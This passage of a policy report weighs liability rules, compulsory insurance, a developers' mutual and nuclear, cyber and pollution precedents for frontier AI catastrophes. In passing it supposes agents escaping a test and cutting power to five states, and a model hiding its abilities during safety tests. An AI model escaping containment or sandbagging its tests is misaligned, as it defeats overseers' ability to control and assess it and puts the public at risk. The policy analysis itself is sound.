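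Abraham and Schwarcz also deny insurers credit for deductibles, because a deductible is just the part of the loss that the insurance doesn't cover. Trout thinks they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can change behavior a good deal. Trout also accepts that many insurers have failed to reduce harm, while Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can reduce it.

The most worrying failures are those where an insurer reduces lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites research that found insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer not to keep written records of a model's alarming behavior. That advice would help the developer less under strict liability, because victims wouldn't need the records to prove carelessness. They might still need them to prove which model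 hurt them.

### Is frontier AI insurable?

Insurers prefer to cover risks that involve many independent losses, known odds, and a limit on how large the losses can get. Car crashes meet all these conditions, but frontier AI fits each of them poorly.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so the insurer can plan for a bad year of about $200 million. But if all the hospitals use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in it causes every agent to fail on the same day, the insurer would still pay an average of $100 million a year, but a bad year would cost it $10 billion.

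Covering the developers themselves doesn't spread the risk much, because there are so few of them. If five thorough developers each released one model a year and bought $20 billion of cover for it, their insurer could expect to pay $20 billion about once every 50 years. It would need premiums of $400 million a year to break even. But it would face an 18% chance of a $20 billion claim within the first ten years, and would collect only $4 billion in premiums over that time. It would therefore need a lot of investors' money from the start, and the investors would expect a return.

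The odds of large AI losses aren't known either. EconoFact lists the lack of reliable incident data as one reason insurers doubt they can cover such losses. Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before anyone had a record of satellite losses, and they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk.

Trout's own review of how insurers handled other catastrophes partly supports Weil. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely. Life insurers, for example, had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. But the long lockdowns caught insurers covering business interruptions badly off guard. Trout adds that governments and markets hadn't foreseen the lockdowns either.

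An insurer can cap its losses by writing a limit into the policy, but the public remains exposed to losses above that limit. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion to cover every kind of claim, according to Trout. The $100 billion blackout would use up about a tenth of that surplus. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than 14 times the surplus.

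Insurers facing a risk like this may refuse to cover it. If they do cover it, Trout expects them to exclude much of the danger, charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year, or both. For $20 billion of cover, that would be over $2 billion a year, although a thorough developer's expected claims in the example are only $80 million per model. Such a premium would mostly compensate the insurer for its uncertainty and idle capital. It would encourage precautions only if the insurer lowered it noticeably for a careful developer.

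### The market in late 2026

By autumn 2026, insurers were making it easier to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that year and was considering more for agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. AIG and Chubb were among the insurers that could use them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had already asked regulators for permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by chatbots and agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people saw the technology as too much of a "black box".

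Most existing cover for AI risk was accidental. Aon, an insurance broker, estimated that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carried came from policies that didn't mention AI, so neither insurers nor their customers could be sure what was covered. An insurer that hasn't noticed it is covering a risk won't inspect anybody's precautions against it. Excluding AI from those policies could therefore help insurers regulate safety, if companies then bought separate AI policies from insurers who had studied the danger. But Marsh, the largest broker, opposed exclusions, calling them a "backward step" that would cause more disputes. Gregory Allen feared that companies would hesitate to use AI they couldn't insure (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026).

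The separate policies were small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

OpenAI had found the same problem a year earlier. It had secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering whether to set aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using some of its own money toward a $1.5 billion settlement.

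Anthropic gave investors a starker warning in the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026. According to National Law Review, the statement said that covering a catastrophic AI incident might take more money or expertise than is available to any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies have good reason to list every conceivable danger in these documents. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. But Lewin-Smith, who would profit from selling such cover, agreed that it wasn't available.

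Anthropic's doubt about insurers' expertise matters as much as its doubt about money, because an insurer has to understand a precaution before it can sensibly require it. Small policies give insurers little reason to develop that expertise. If Munich Re's $50 million were the only cover for the $100 billion blackout, moving a developer from no precautions to thorough ones would reduce expected claims by just $800,000 per model, which might pay for a couple of engineers. Insurers do often run simulations before covering a model to see how frequently it makes mistakes, and this gives the developer a rough audit. But a test designed for a $50 million policy probably concentrates on errors that cost tens of millions of dollars.

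David Sacks, by then on a White House task force on AI, saw another use for insurance. Most large companies buy policies that protect their directors and executives from personal liability. He suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the industry's new voluntary agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny the executives that protection. This could make executives take reports seriously, but it could also lead them to discourage staff from writing any.

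### Making developers buy cover

Weil wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as an alternative to proposals in which they hire private auditors to certify their safety. An auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as the credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but it has to pay the claims if it has been too lenient.

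The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It could require more cover as models became more capable, for example $1 billion for a model that can find flaws in simple code and $20 billion for one that can attack a power grid. Insurers would base premiums on the computing power that went into a model, the results of its safety tests and how widely people could use it. Policies would last a year, but the insurer would reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new training run or the open release of a model.

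Requiring developers to carry insurance spares the government from deciding which precautions they need. To set the minimum coverage, though, the government still has to estimate how much damage a model could do, which requires some knowledge of the model's abilities. The insurer has little at stake if the minimum is too low, and the requirement amounts to a ban if the minimum is more than insurers will sell.

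Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme disasters. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $1 trillion disaster has no financial reason to care whether the loss might reach $10 trillion. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some direct government oversight of extreme risks. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) instead proposes dividing the losses among three layers. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest ones.

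Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement could waste most of the benefit. Suppose a law made thousands of companies that build or use AI buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, but let insurers exclude attacks on infrastructure. Insurers would compete for this business by charging whatever won customers, and would learn the risk from later claims. They would have little reason to inspect any one company closely. The largest developers would avoid outside insurers and use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A Google captive would presumably be as optimistic about Google's risks as Google is.

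He would prefer an insurance requirement that applied only to a few major developers and only to catastrophes that hurt people other than their customers. Developers would have to carry a lot of cover and couldn't rely on their own captive insurers. Ideally, a single specialized insurer would cover all of them. It could recover the cost of its research because no rival could take its customers, and it could insist on thorough precautions without losing developers to a less strict insurer. This answers one of Abraham and Schwarcz's objections, but it also makes the whole industry depend on one insurer's judgment. A developer with a better idea for containing its agents would have no other insurer to turn to if that one didn't believe in it.

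### An insurer that the developers own

Trout's preferred insurer is a mutual. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in 1752 in Philadelphia, a crowded city of wooden houses, and that it encouraged people to build in brick. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026), the same three propose a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research.

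Developers that have to share the cost of a careless rival's accident would want that rival to be more careful, but they have no right to enter its laboratory. Through a mutual insurer, they could send inspectors, raise the careless member's premium, and openly agree on safety practices. Trout thinks a government requirement to join could protect such agreements from antitrust law, which would give Amodei part of what he wanted from a waiver.

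But a mutual relies mostly on its members' money. Five developers that each contributed $20 billion could cover the $100 billion blackout once, and would then have to refill the fund. They might also overlook the same risks. If they all believed that a certain test was good enough, their mutual would probably accept it too. They could also use common safety rules to charge a new competitor more than its risk justified and keep it out of the market. A government would probably have to put some outsiders on the board.

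Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. An insurer sells a bond that pays investors a high rate of interest, and if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps their money to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests using these bonds to pass extreme AI risk to hedge funds and other large investors. The investors would need a clear definition of the disaster. They and the insurer can easily agree on whether a hurricane struck Florida, but they might argue for years about whether a model caused a blackout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists catastrophe bonds alongside a developers' mutual and government support as possible tools for extreme risks.

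Some of the people who make these proposals sell AI insurance, though Weil and Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, are academics. Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, helped found. The company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and a law requiring AI insurance could bring it a great deal of business. Their arguments may still be right, and Trout is frank about insurers' failures, but their claim that insurance works better than other kinds of regulation needs more independent support.

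### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. Its plan, which doesn't depend on anyone selling more insurance, is to invent possible AI catastrophes systematically and refine them, so that analysts have something to assess besides the historical record.

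*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains how the government could organize this. The US Treasury already runs such an exercise for terrorism. Each year it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much they would have to pay. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the program must take part, and at least 90% respond. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

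An AI version might describe agents that escape from a test and cut power to five states. Insurers would estimate the cost of spoiled food, closed shops and deaths in hospitals. They already estimate losses like these for storms and cyberattacks, so they wouldn't need to understand how the agents worked. Their estimates would help a legislature decide how much insurance to require. They could also expose weaknesses that people could fix before an accident, such as hospitals with too little fuel for their generators.

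But the exercise estimates only the size of the loss, L. A developer still wouldn't know p(x), which everyone was missing: how likely the agents are to escape, and how much a given precaution would reduce that probability. The answers may also be less careful than real insurance prices, because an insurer doesn't have to pay for misjudging an imaginary disaster.

Carpenter and his co-authors concede that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than a terrorist attack, with one disaster setting off others. They still think the exercise is worth trying because it is cheap and because insurers would curb both wild speculation and complacency.

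### Can an insurer write a standard that engineers cannot?

An insurer would need the same specialists that a regulator or an auditor would. If those specialists don't know how to show that a model is safe, they won't be able to do it for an insurer either.

A law that requires a model to pass a test needs a pass mark, but an insurer can raise the premium a little for every question the developer can't answer, without anyone deciding in advance how much examination is enough. Weil calls this a tax on "opacity and misalignment". If independent experts couldn't tell whether a model was hiding its abilities during tests, the insurer could charge an extra $50 million, which would give the developer a reason to spend up to that much on making the model easier to examine.

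Over time, an insurer could also turn claims into rules. If 30 companies lost data because their agents had permission to delete backups, the insurer could refuse to cover the next company that gave an agent that permission. It would see accidents at many companies, including some settled privately, and could change its conditions every year without waiting for legislation. For common failures like this, insurers might well produce a useful standard before anyone else.

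The liability rule would affect how demanding that standard was. Trout points out that under negligence, an insurer mainly wants its customers to match the rest of the industry, because courts often treat common practice as due care. If the industry took only basic precautions, the insurer would gain little by demanding thorough ones. A single insurer for the whole industry might resist better safety research, since a new precaution could make its other customers look careless. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer has to pay for the accident regardless of what other companies were doing.

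Insurers can't learn about the $100 billion blackout from claims, because the first claim could bankrupt them. Weil thinks they could reduce the danger anyway. Stronger test environments, better protection against theft and closer monitoring of agents would prevent many smaller losses, and he expects the same precautions to make a catastrophe less likely. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, since better containment would have prevented it and would also help against far more dangerous agents. But engineers already know how to improve containment. An insurer could require a developer to isolate its test environment, but it would be no use requiring proof that a model would never try to escape, because nobody yet knows what would count as proof.

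## What happened when other catastrophic risks were left to liability and insurance?

Insurers had a similar problem in 1957, when American power companies wanted to build nuclear reactors. They had no record of reactor accidents to base prices on, and one bad accident might have ruined any insurer that covered it in full. Together they were willing to risk only $60 million per plant, and the power companies were reluctant to build while they could be liable for damage above that amount. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year to overcome this reluctance and to make sure victims would have money to claim, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the federal nuclear regulator.

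The Act never replaced safety rules. A company needs a federal license to run a commercial reactor and must follow federal safety regulations for as long as it runs one. The record of nuclear power therefore can't show how well liability and insurance would work alone.

### Who pays for a reactor accident?

As of July 2025, the owner of a US nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors covered, this second layer would provide up to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total from both layers to just over $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

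| Harm to the public | Paid by the site's insurers | Owed for each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5bn | $500m | About $47m | Nothing |
| $100bn | $500m | About $166m | About $84bn |

Victims of a large accident might wait years for some of this money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), an owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

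The scheme does make claims simpler. The same insurance and shared fund pay even if a contractor's faulty valve caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company was to blame. Lawyers call this channeling, and many other countries go further by letting victims sue only the operator. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that reactor owners must also waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, which makes their liability close to strict.

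The main American test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available, and they advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The system handled a modest loss well, and no American accident has yet come near the cap.

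Critics call the cap a subsidy, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. An ordinary company that caused $100 billion of harm would owe all of it, whereas reactor owners and their insurers would owe about $16 billion. The subsidy's value depends on the chance of such an accident. At 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the unpaid $84 billion would amount to an expected $840,000 per reactor each year, which is less than the $1.1 million average premium for a site with one reactor. At 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be worth $8.4 million. But few power companies could pay $100 billion anyway. Without the Act, victims might have a legal right to the whole sum but collect less than they would under the cap.

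### What made reactor owners careful?

A nuclear reactor owner whose carelessness causes an accident pays no more per reactor into the shared fund than owners who had nothing to do with it. The careless owner's insurers pay the first $500 million of claims, but the average premium for that cover was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, so an owner would save little even if the insurance were free. The risk of losing its own reactor gives an owner a much stronger financial reason to prevent accidents.

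The shared fund does give other owners a reason to watch a careless one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against all of them. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practices among them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes one company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

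INPO gets some of its power from a federal rule. Since Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up its own reactor. Only one insurer, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this coverage, and its members must belong to INPO. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing insurance that the government requires.

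Liability insurers inspect nuclear plants too. They all sell this cover through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends specialist engineers to the plants and makes recommendations to the owners. The pool has no competitors, much like the single specialized insurer that Trout wants for AI.

Insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. For a fleet of 94 reactors, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every two centuries by the government's. Trout says the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. He adds that critical safety incidents have since fallen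 by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and we can't tell from the fall in incidents how much insurers and regulators each contributed.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and all of them would suffer if one frightened the public. But power companies mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by teaching each other to run reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and may not want to show rivals how they work.

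The dangers of AI also differ from those of nuclear power. Engineers knew that the main threat from a reactor was overheated fuel releasing radioactive material, and the amount of material at a site puts some limit on the harm. They understand less about how a frontier model could fail, and thieves who copied one could run it anywhere. AI developers also don't need a federal license, so if an insurer refused to cover a developer, a regulator might not shut it down.

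### Why did cyber insurers do so little for security?

Cyber insurance developed under much less regulation. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report thefts of personal information. Such laws let people discover that a company had lost their data, and many sued. Companies then bought insurance against the lawsuits. In a 2015 survey, companies that suffered a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, more than they spent on detecting and investigating the breach.

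Officials hoped insurers would make computer networks safer, as fire insurers had done for buildings. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Insurers were supposed to learn from claims which precautions worked, charge careful companies less, and update their policies every year, faster than legislators could act. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen.

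One reason was that insurers had poor information. Companies didn't have to report many kinds of attack, and hackers changed their methods once defenses improved, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. A surge in ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, caught insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020, and they raised premiums sharply.

Insurers also had trouble judging a customer's security. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to protect some old accounts this way. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might save nothing.

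Some insurers made it harder for companies to learn from cyberattacks. Trout describes cases where lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because victims might use a written report to prove negligence. This could save the insurer money in court but leave the company just as easy to hack again.

Trout thinks insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have broadly agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity if it rises as a company does more business, though it doesn't reward precautions.

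These examples weaken the claim that cyber insurers can't improve security, but they don't show that insured companies suffered fewer breaches than similar uninsured ones. Schwarcz and Wolff also don't measure how much early regulation would have improved security. Their evidence about premiums is more direct, since a premium based on revenue and industry gives a company no reason to take more care. They recommend compulsory incident reports, audits and tests for AI, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

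Like cyber insurers, AI insurers would face clever attackers, at least in cases of misuse, and many customers who depend on the same few systems. Frontier developers would be easier to inspect than thousands of retailers because there are so few of them. But cyber insurers took years to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication, even though it was a known precaution. Insurers of frontier models would also have to find out which precautions work.

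### When insurers stopped covering terrorism

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, by Trout's account, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require this cover before they lend, so major construction projects and commercial aviation stalled. In 2002, Congress created a federal backstop. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and after a large enough attack the Treasury pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible.

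The backstop made terrorism insurance available again at a subsidized price. It is hard to credit the backstop with preventing attacks, since the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists target it. Moral hazard is a fairly small concern for the same reason. An AI developer has far more control over whether its agents escape from a test, so cheap federal cover could make it noticeably less careful unless the government charged more for riskier models.

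A sudden loss of cover could easily happen again with AI. Allen cites a report that by April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Insurers had begun to withdraw from AI before suffering an enormous loss like the one that made them withdraw after September 11.

### Leaking tanks and abandoned wells

The effects of liability and insurance have been measured better for pollution. In the late 1980s, the federal government required gas stations to show that they could pay to clean up leaks from their underground fuel tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to pay for the cleanups. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, however old or rusty it was, and fuel taxes covered most of the cost.

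By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged according to the risk. In 2004, one charged $185 a year to insure a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It gave a 10% discount for an advanced leak detector and raised the price after a leak.

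*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used Illinois and Indiana to estimate what would have happened in Michigan without the change. It followed about 236,000 tanks over 14 years and found that leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, each of which would have cost an average of about $125,000 to clean up. Leaks fell partly because owners replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked.

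The study has weaknesses. Only one state made the change, and installation dates were missing for more than half the tanks in Illinois and Indiana, so the researchers estimated how many had been in use each year. Michigan owners might also have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because owners could be fined $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak and inspectors would probably find it anyway.

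Federal rules on leak detection and corrosion applied in all three states, so the study compares two ways of paying for leaks rather than insurance with regulation. Private insurance reduced leaks beyond whatever the rules achieved. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can help with tanks because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore rules that regulators lack the resources to enforce. The enforcement problem applies much less to frontier AI because it has only a handful of companies.

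Oil and gas drilling offers evidence on companies too poor to pay for the damage they cause. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to insure against environmental costs that they couldn't cover themselves. The law took effect for each company when its license came up for renewal, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare companies that already had to comply with those that didn't yet. About 6% of producers left the industry right away. They were mostly small and often had poor environmental records. Much of their production moved to larger, cleaner companies.

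A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the 2001 law, while large drillers' hardly changed. This is what the judgment-proof theory predicts. The state had water protection rules both before and after the law, so here too insurance reinforced regulation.

It didn't solve the whole problem. Texas still has more than 159,000 inactive wells, and more than 11,000, a record, have no solvent owner to plug them, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and some owners may avoid that cost by selling. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to companies with less revenue, and that wells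 that change hands are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could try something similar by transferring an old, risky model to a company with no money.

Evidence on strict liability alone is more mixed. In the 1980s and 1990s, some American states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic waste and others didn't. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution rarer and less severe. But small firms had more releases in the strict liability states, perhaps because risky work had moved to companies with few assets to lose. The overall benefit also appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted strict liability. If states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt it, a simple comparison between states could hide the law's benefit.

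Fuel leaks and polluted wells are much easier to insure against than the risks of a frontier model. Corrosion causes most serious tank leaks, a double wall largely prevents them, and one leak rarely costs an insurer more than it can afford. Insurers could therefore set a sensible discount for a better tank. The shared nuclear fund gives no discount for a safer reactor, so an exact copy of it for AI would lose one of insurance's main advantages, which is rewarding safety with lower premiums.

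### Would the nuclear scheme work for AI?

Trout proposed a version of it in 2024, before he joined an AI insurer. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the way the model failed, the kind of weapon involved or the harm to systems such as power grids. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable.

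If hackers used a model to black out five states, the baker and the ventilator patient's family could claim from the developer without proving carelessness. The developer couldn't blame the company that had adapted the model. Trout thinks this is reasonable because the developer is usually best placed to prevent the harm, especially as models act more independently. It would also avoid much litigation. But the company that adapted the model would have less reason to be careful, which matters if it removed a safeguard.

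Trout uses history to argue for clear liability. In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Insurers' engineers started inspecting factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed substantially in those years, so insurance doesn't explain the whole decline. Insurers also saw enough factory injuries to learn what caused them.

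Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay, since a cap above a company's assets doesn't reduce what victims can collect. He thinks raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably lead developers to cut back their activities rather than take more care. That depends on which precautions are available. With the invented figures used earlier, a developer that could cause $1 trillion of damage would move from thorough to extreme precautions only if it stood to lose more than $600 billion.

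Raising $200 billion would be hard. If commercial insurers provided $20 billion and five developers split the rest, as reactor owners do, each developer would owe up to $36 billion after an accident at any one of them. Anthropic could have paid that from the money it held after its listing, but a developer with $20 billion could not. Each reactor's share of the nuclear fund is only $158 million because the fund is divided among 95 reactors.

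Trout doesn't claim that his scheme could fully replace regulation. He hopes insurers would study the dangers and work out safer designs, which would make good rules easier to write later. With nuclear power, regulation came first. Congress provided for federal licensing of reactors in 1954, three years before it passed the Price-Anderson Act.

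## Are liability and safety rules better combined, and what have lawmakers chosen?

Congress made nuclear power companies subject to both a regulator and a liability scheme. Economists have a general argument for combining the two, which also applies to other industries. Regulators often can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, and companies often expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. Liability can partly make up for what regulators don't know, and safety standards can partly make up for companies' reduced incentive to be careful.

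### Why add a standard to liability?

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell imagines companies that could do different amounts of harm. Each company knows how dangerous it is, but the regulator knows only the range across the industry and has to set one standard for all of them. Any single standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous.

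Liability doesn't have this problem, since a company that could do more harm expects to pay more. But it gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm if victims don't always sue or companies can't always pay. A company then minimizes x + p(x) × r × min(L, A), where r is the chance that its victims sue and, as before, L is the harm and A is the company's assets.

Suppose three developers are each about to release a model, and precautions cost as much and work as well as in the earlier example. An accident would do $40 billion of harm with the first model, $80 billion with the second and $200 billion with the third. All three developers could pay for the harm, but there is only a 50% chance that victims would sue. The table shows the precautions each developer would take, and the total cost of precautions and expected harm.

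| Policy | $40bn model | $80bn model | $200bn model | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal precautions | None | Basic | Thorough | $3.9bn |
| Liability alone | None | None | Thorough | $4.2bn |
| Best standard alone | Thorough | Thorough | Thorough | $4.28bn |
| Low standard plus liability | Basic | Basic | Thorough | $4.0bn |

With liability alone, the second developer expects to pay for only $40 billion of harm, so it takes no precautions. A regulator relying on a standard alone would require thorough precautions from every developer, which would waste $360 million on the first model. If developers can also be sued, the regulator can require just basic precautions. The third developer will take thorough ones anyway, because it expects to pay for $100 billion of harm.

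Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally as long as liability isn't too weak. The best standard is then lower than the one a regulator would set without liability, though still higher than the safest company needs. If the developers expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, none would take precautions to avoid lawsuits, so the regulator would have to require thorough precautions from all three, and liability would add nothing. If they always expected to pay in full, each would choose the ideal precautions and society wouldn't need a standard.

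Liability adds almost nothing to a safety standard when it comes to the worst AI disasters. If every model could do $10 trillion of harm, extreme precautions would be best for society, but even Anthropic would have too little money for the threat of lawsuits to make it take them. A standard would have to require those precautions, unless courts could also make developers pay for near misses, as Weil proposes.

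Shavell's argument also fits frontier AI less well because his model assumes that the regulator knows exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk, though not which companies are dangerous. With frontier AI, a government could inspect the few companies closely, but nobody could tell it how much most precautions help. His model therefore supports a low standard made up of precautions that people already understand, such as isolating a test environment, but it doesn't show how to write a rule against deception by an AI system.

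He also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. If companies underestimate the harm they could do, their mistake adds to the weakness of liability, and a stricter standard can make up for both. If they overestimate it, their mistake partly offsets that weakness. An AI regulator could gain such knowledge by collecting incident reports from every developer.

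The Trump administration has demanded such reports. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The group didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), by Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, argues for combining the tools for a different reason: companies may not know how much care a court will demand. In the earlier example of lenient courts, the developer stopped at basic precautions because they gave it a 60% chance of winning in court. A rule requiring thorough precautions would cost the developer another $100 million but leave society $100 million better off after that expense.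 Kolstad and his co-authors concluded that safety rules can correct this weakness of negligence law. They too found that the rule should be less strict than it would be if nobody could sue.

A minimum standard can't stop a company from taking too much care, though. With strict courts, the developer in the earlier example took extreme precautions because they guaranteed that it would win. A rule requiring thorough precautions wouldn't change that, because the developer would already be doing more. But if courts accepted compliance with the rule as proof of due care, the developer would take thorough precautions for $1 billion instead of extreme ones for $1.3 billion, and society would be $250 million better off. This is the economic case for a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it has met a stated requirement.

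### Gap-filler or centerpiece?

In their 2024 Lawfare article, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung accept that tort law and regulation can work together, but they want tort law mostly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Their best argument is that damages can't adequately deter a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for it. They also worry that courts would adapt too slowly, and that a reckless company might press ahead regardless of the legal penalties.

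Weil replied that legislatures could fix each of these problems without giving regulation the main role, by adopting his proposals for punitive damages, statutory liability rules and compulsory insurance. His best argument was that regulators can enforce established safety practices but can't easily make a company discover new ones. He added that a company that expects to pay for accidents will probably take precautions that are clearly worth their cost, even if no rule requires them.

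That last point depends on the company expecting to pay for most of the harm. The developer of the $80 billion model in the example would skip basic precautions that would save society $300 million, because its victims might not sue. A rule requiring those precautions would help, even though it would contain nothing new. But Weil is right that such a rule gives the developer no reason to invent anything better.

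They also disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents. Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought it might be a good model for AI. Weil argued that a cap makes more sense for a technology that regulators know how to make safe, such as nuclear power, which has turned out to be about as safe as wind and solar. He blames federal safety rules for almost entirely stifling new reactors. He wrote that nobody knows which rules would make a very capable AI model safe, so its developer or the developer's insurer should bear the risk of a catastrophe, rather than leaving the public to bear losses above a cap.

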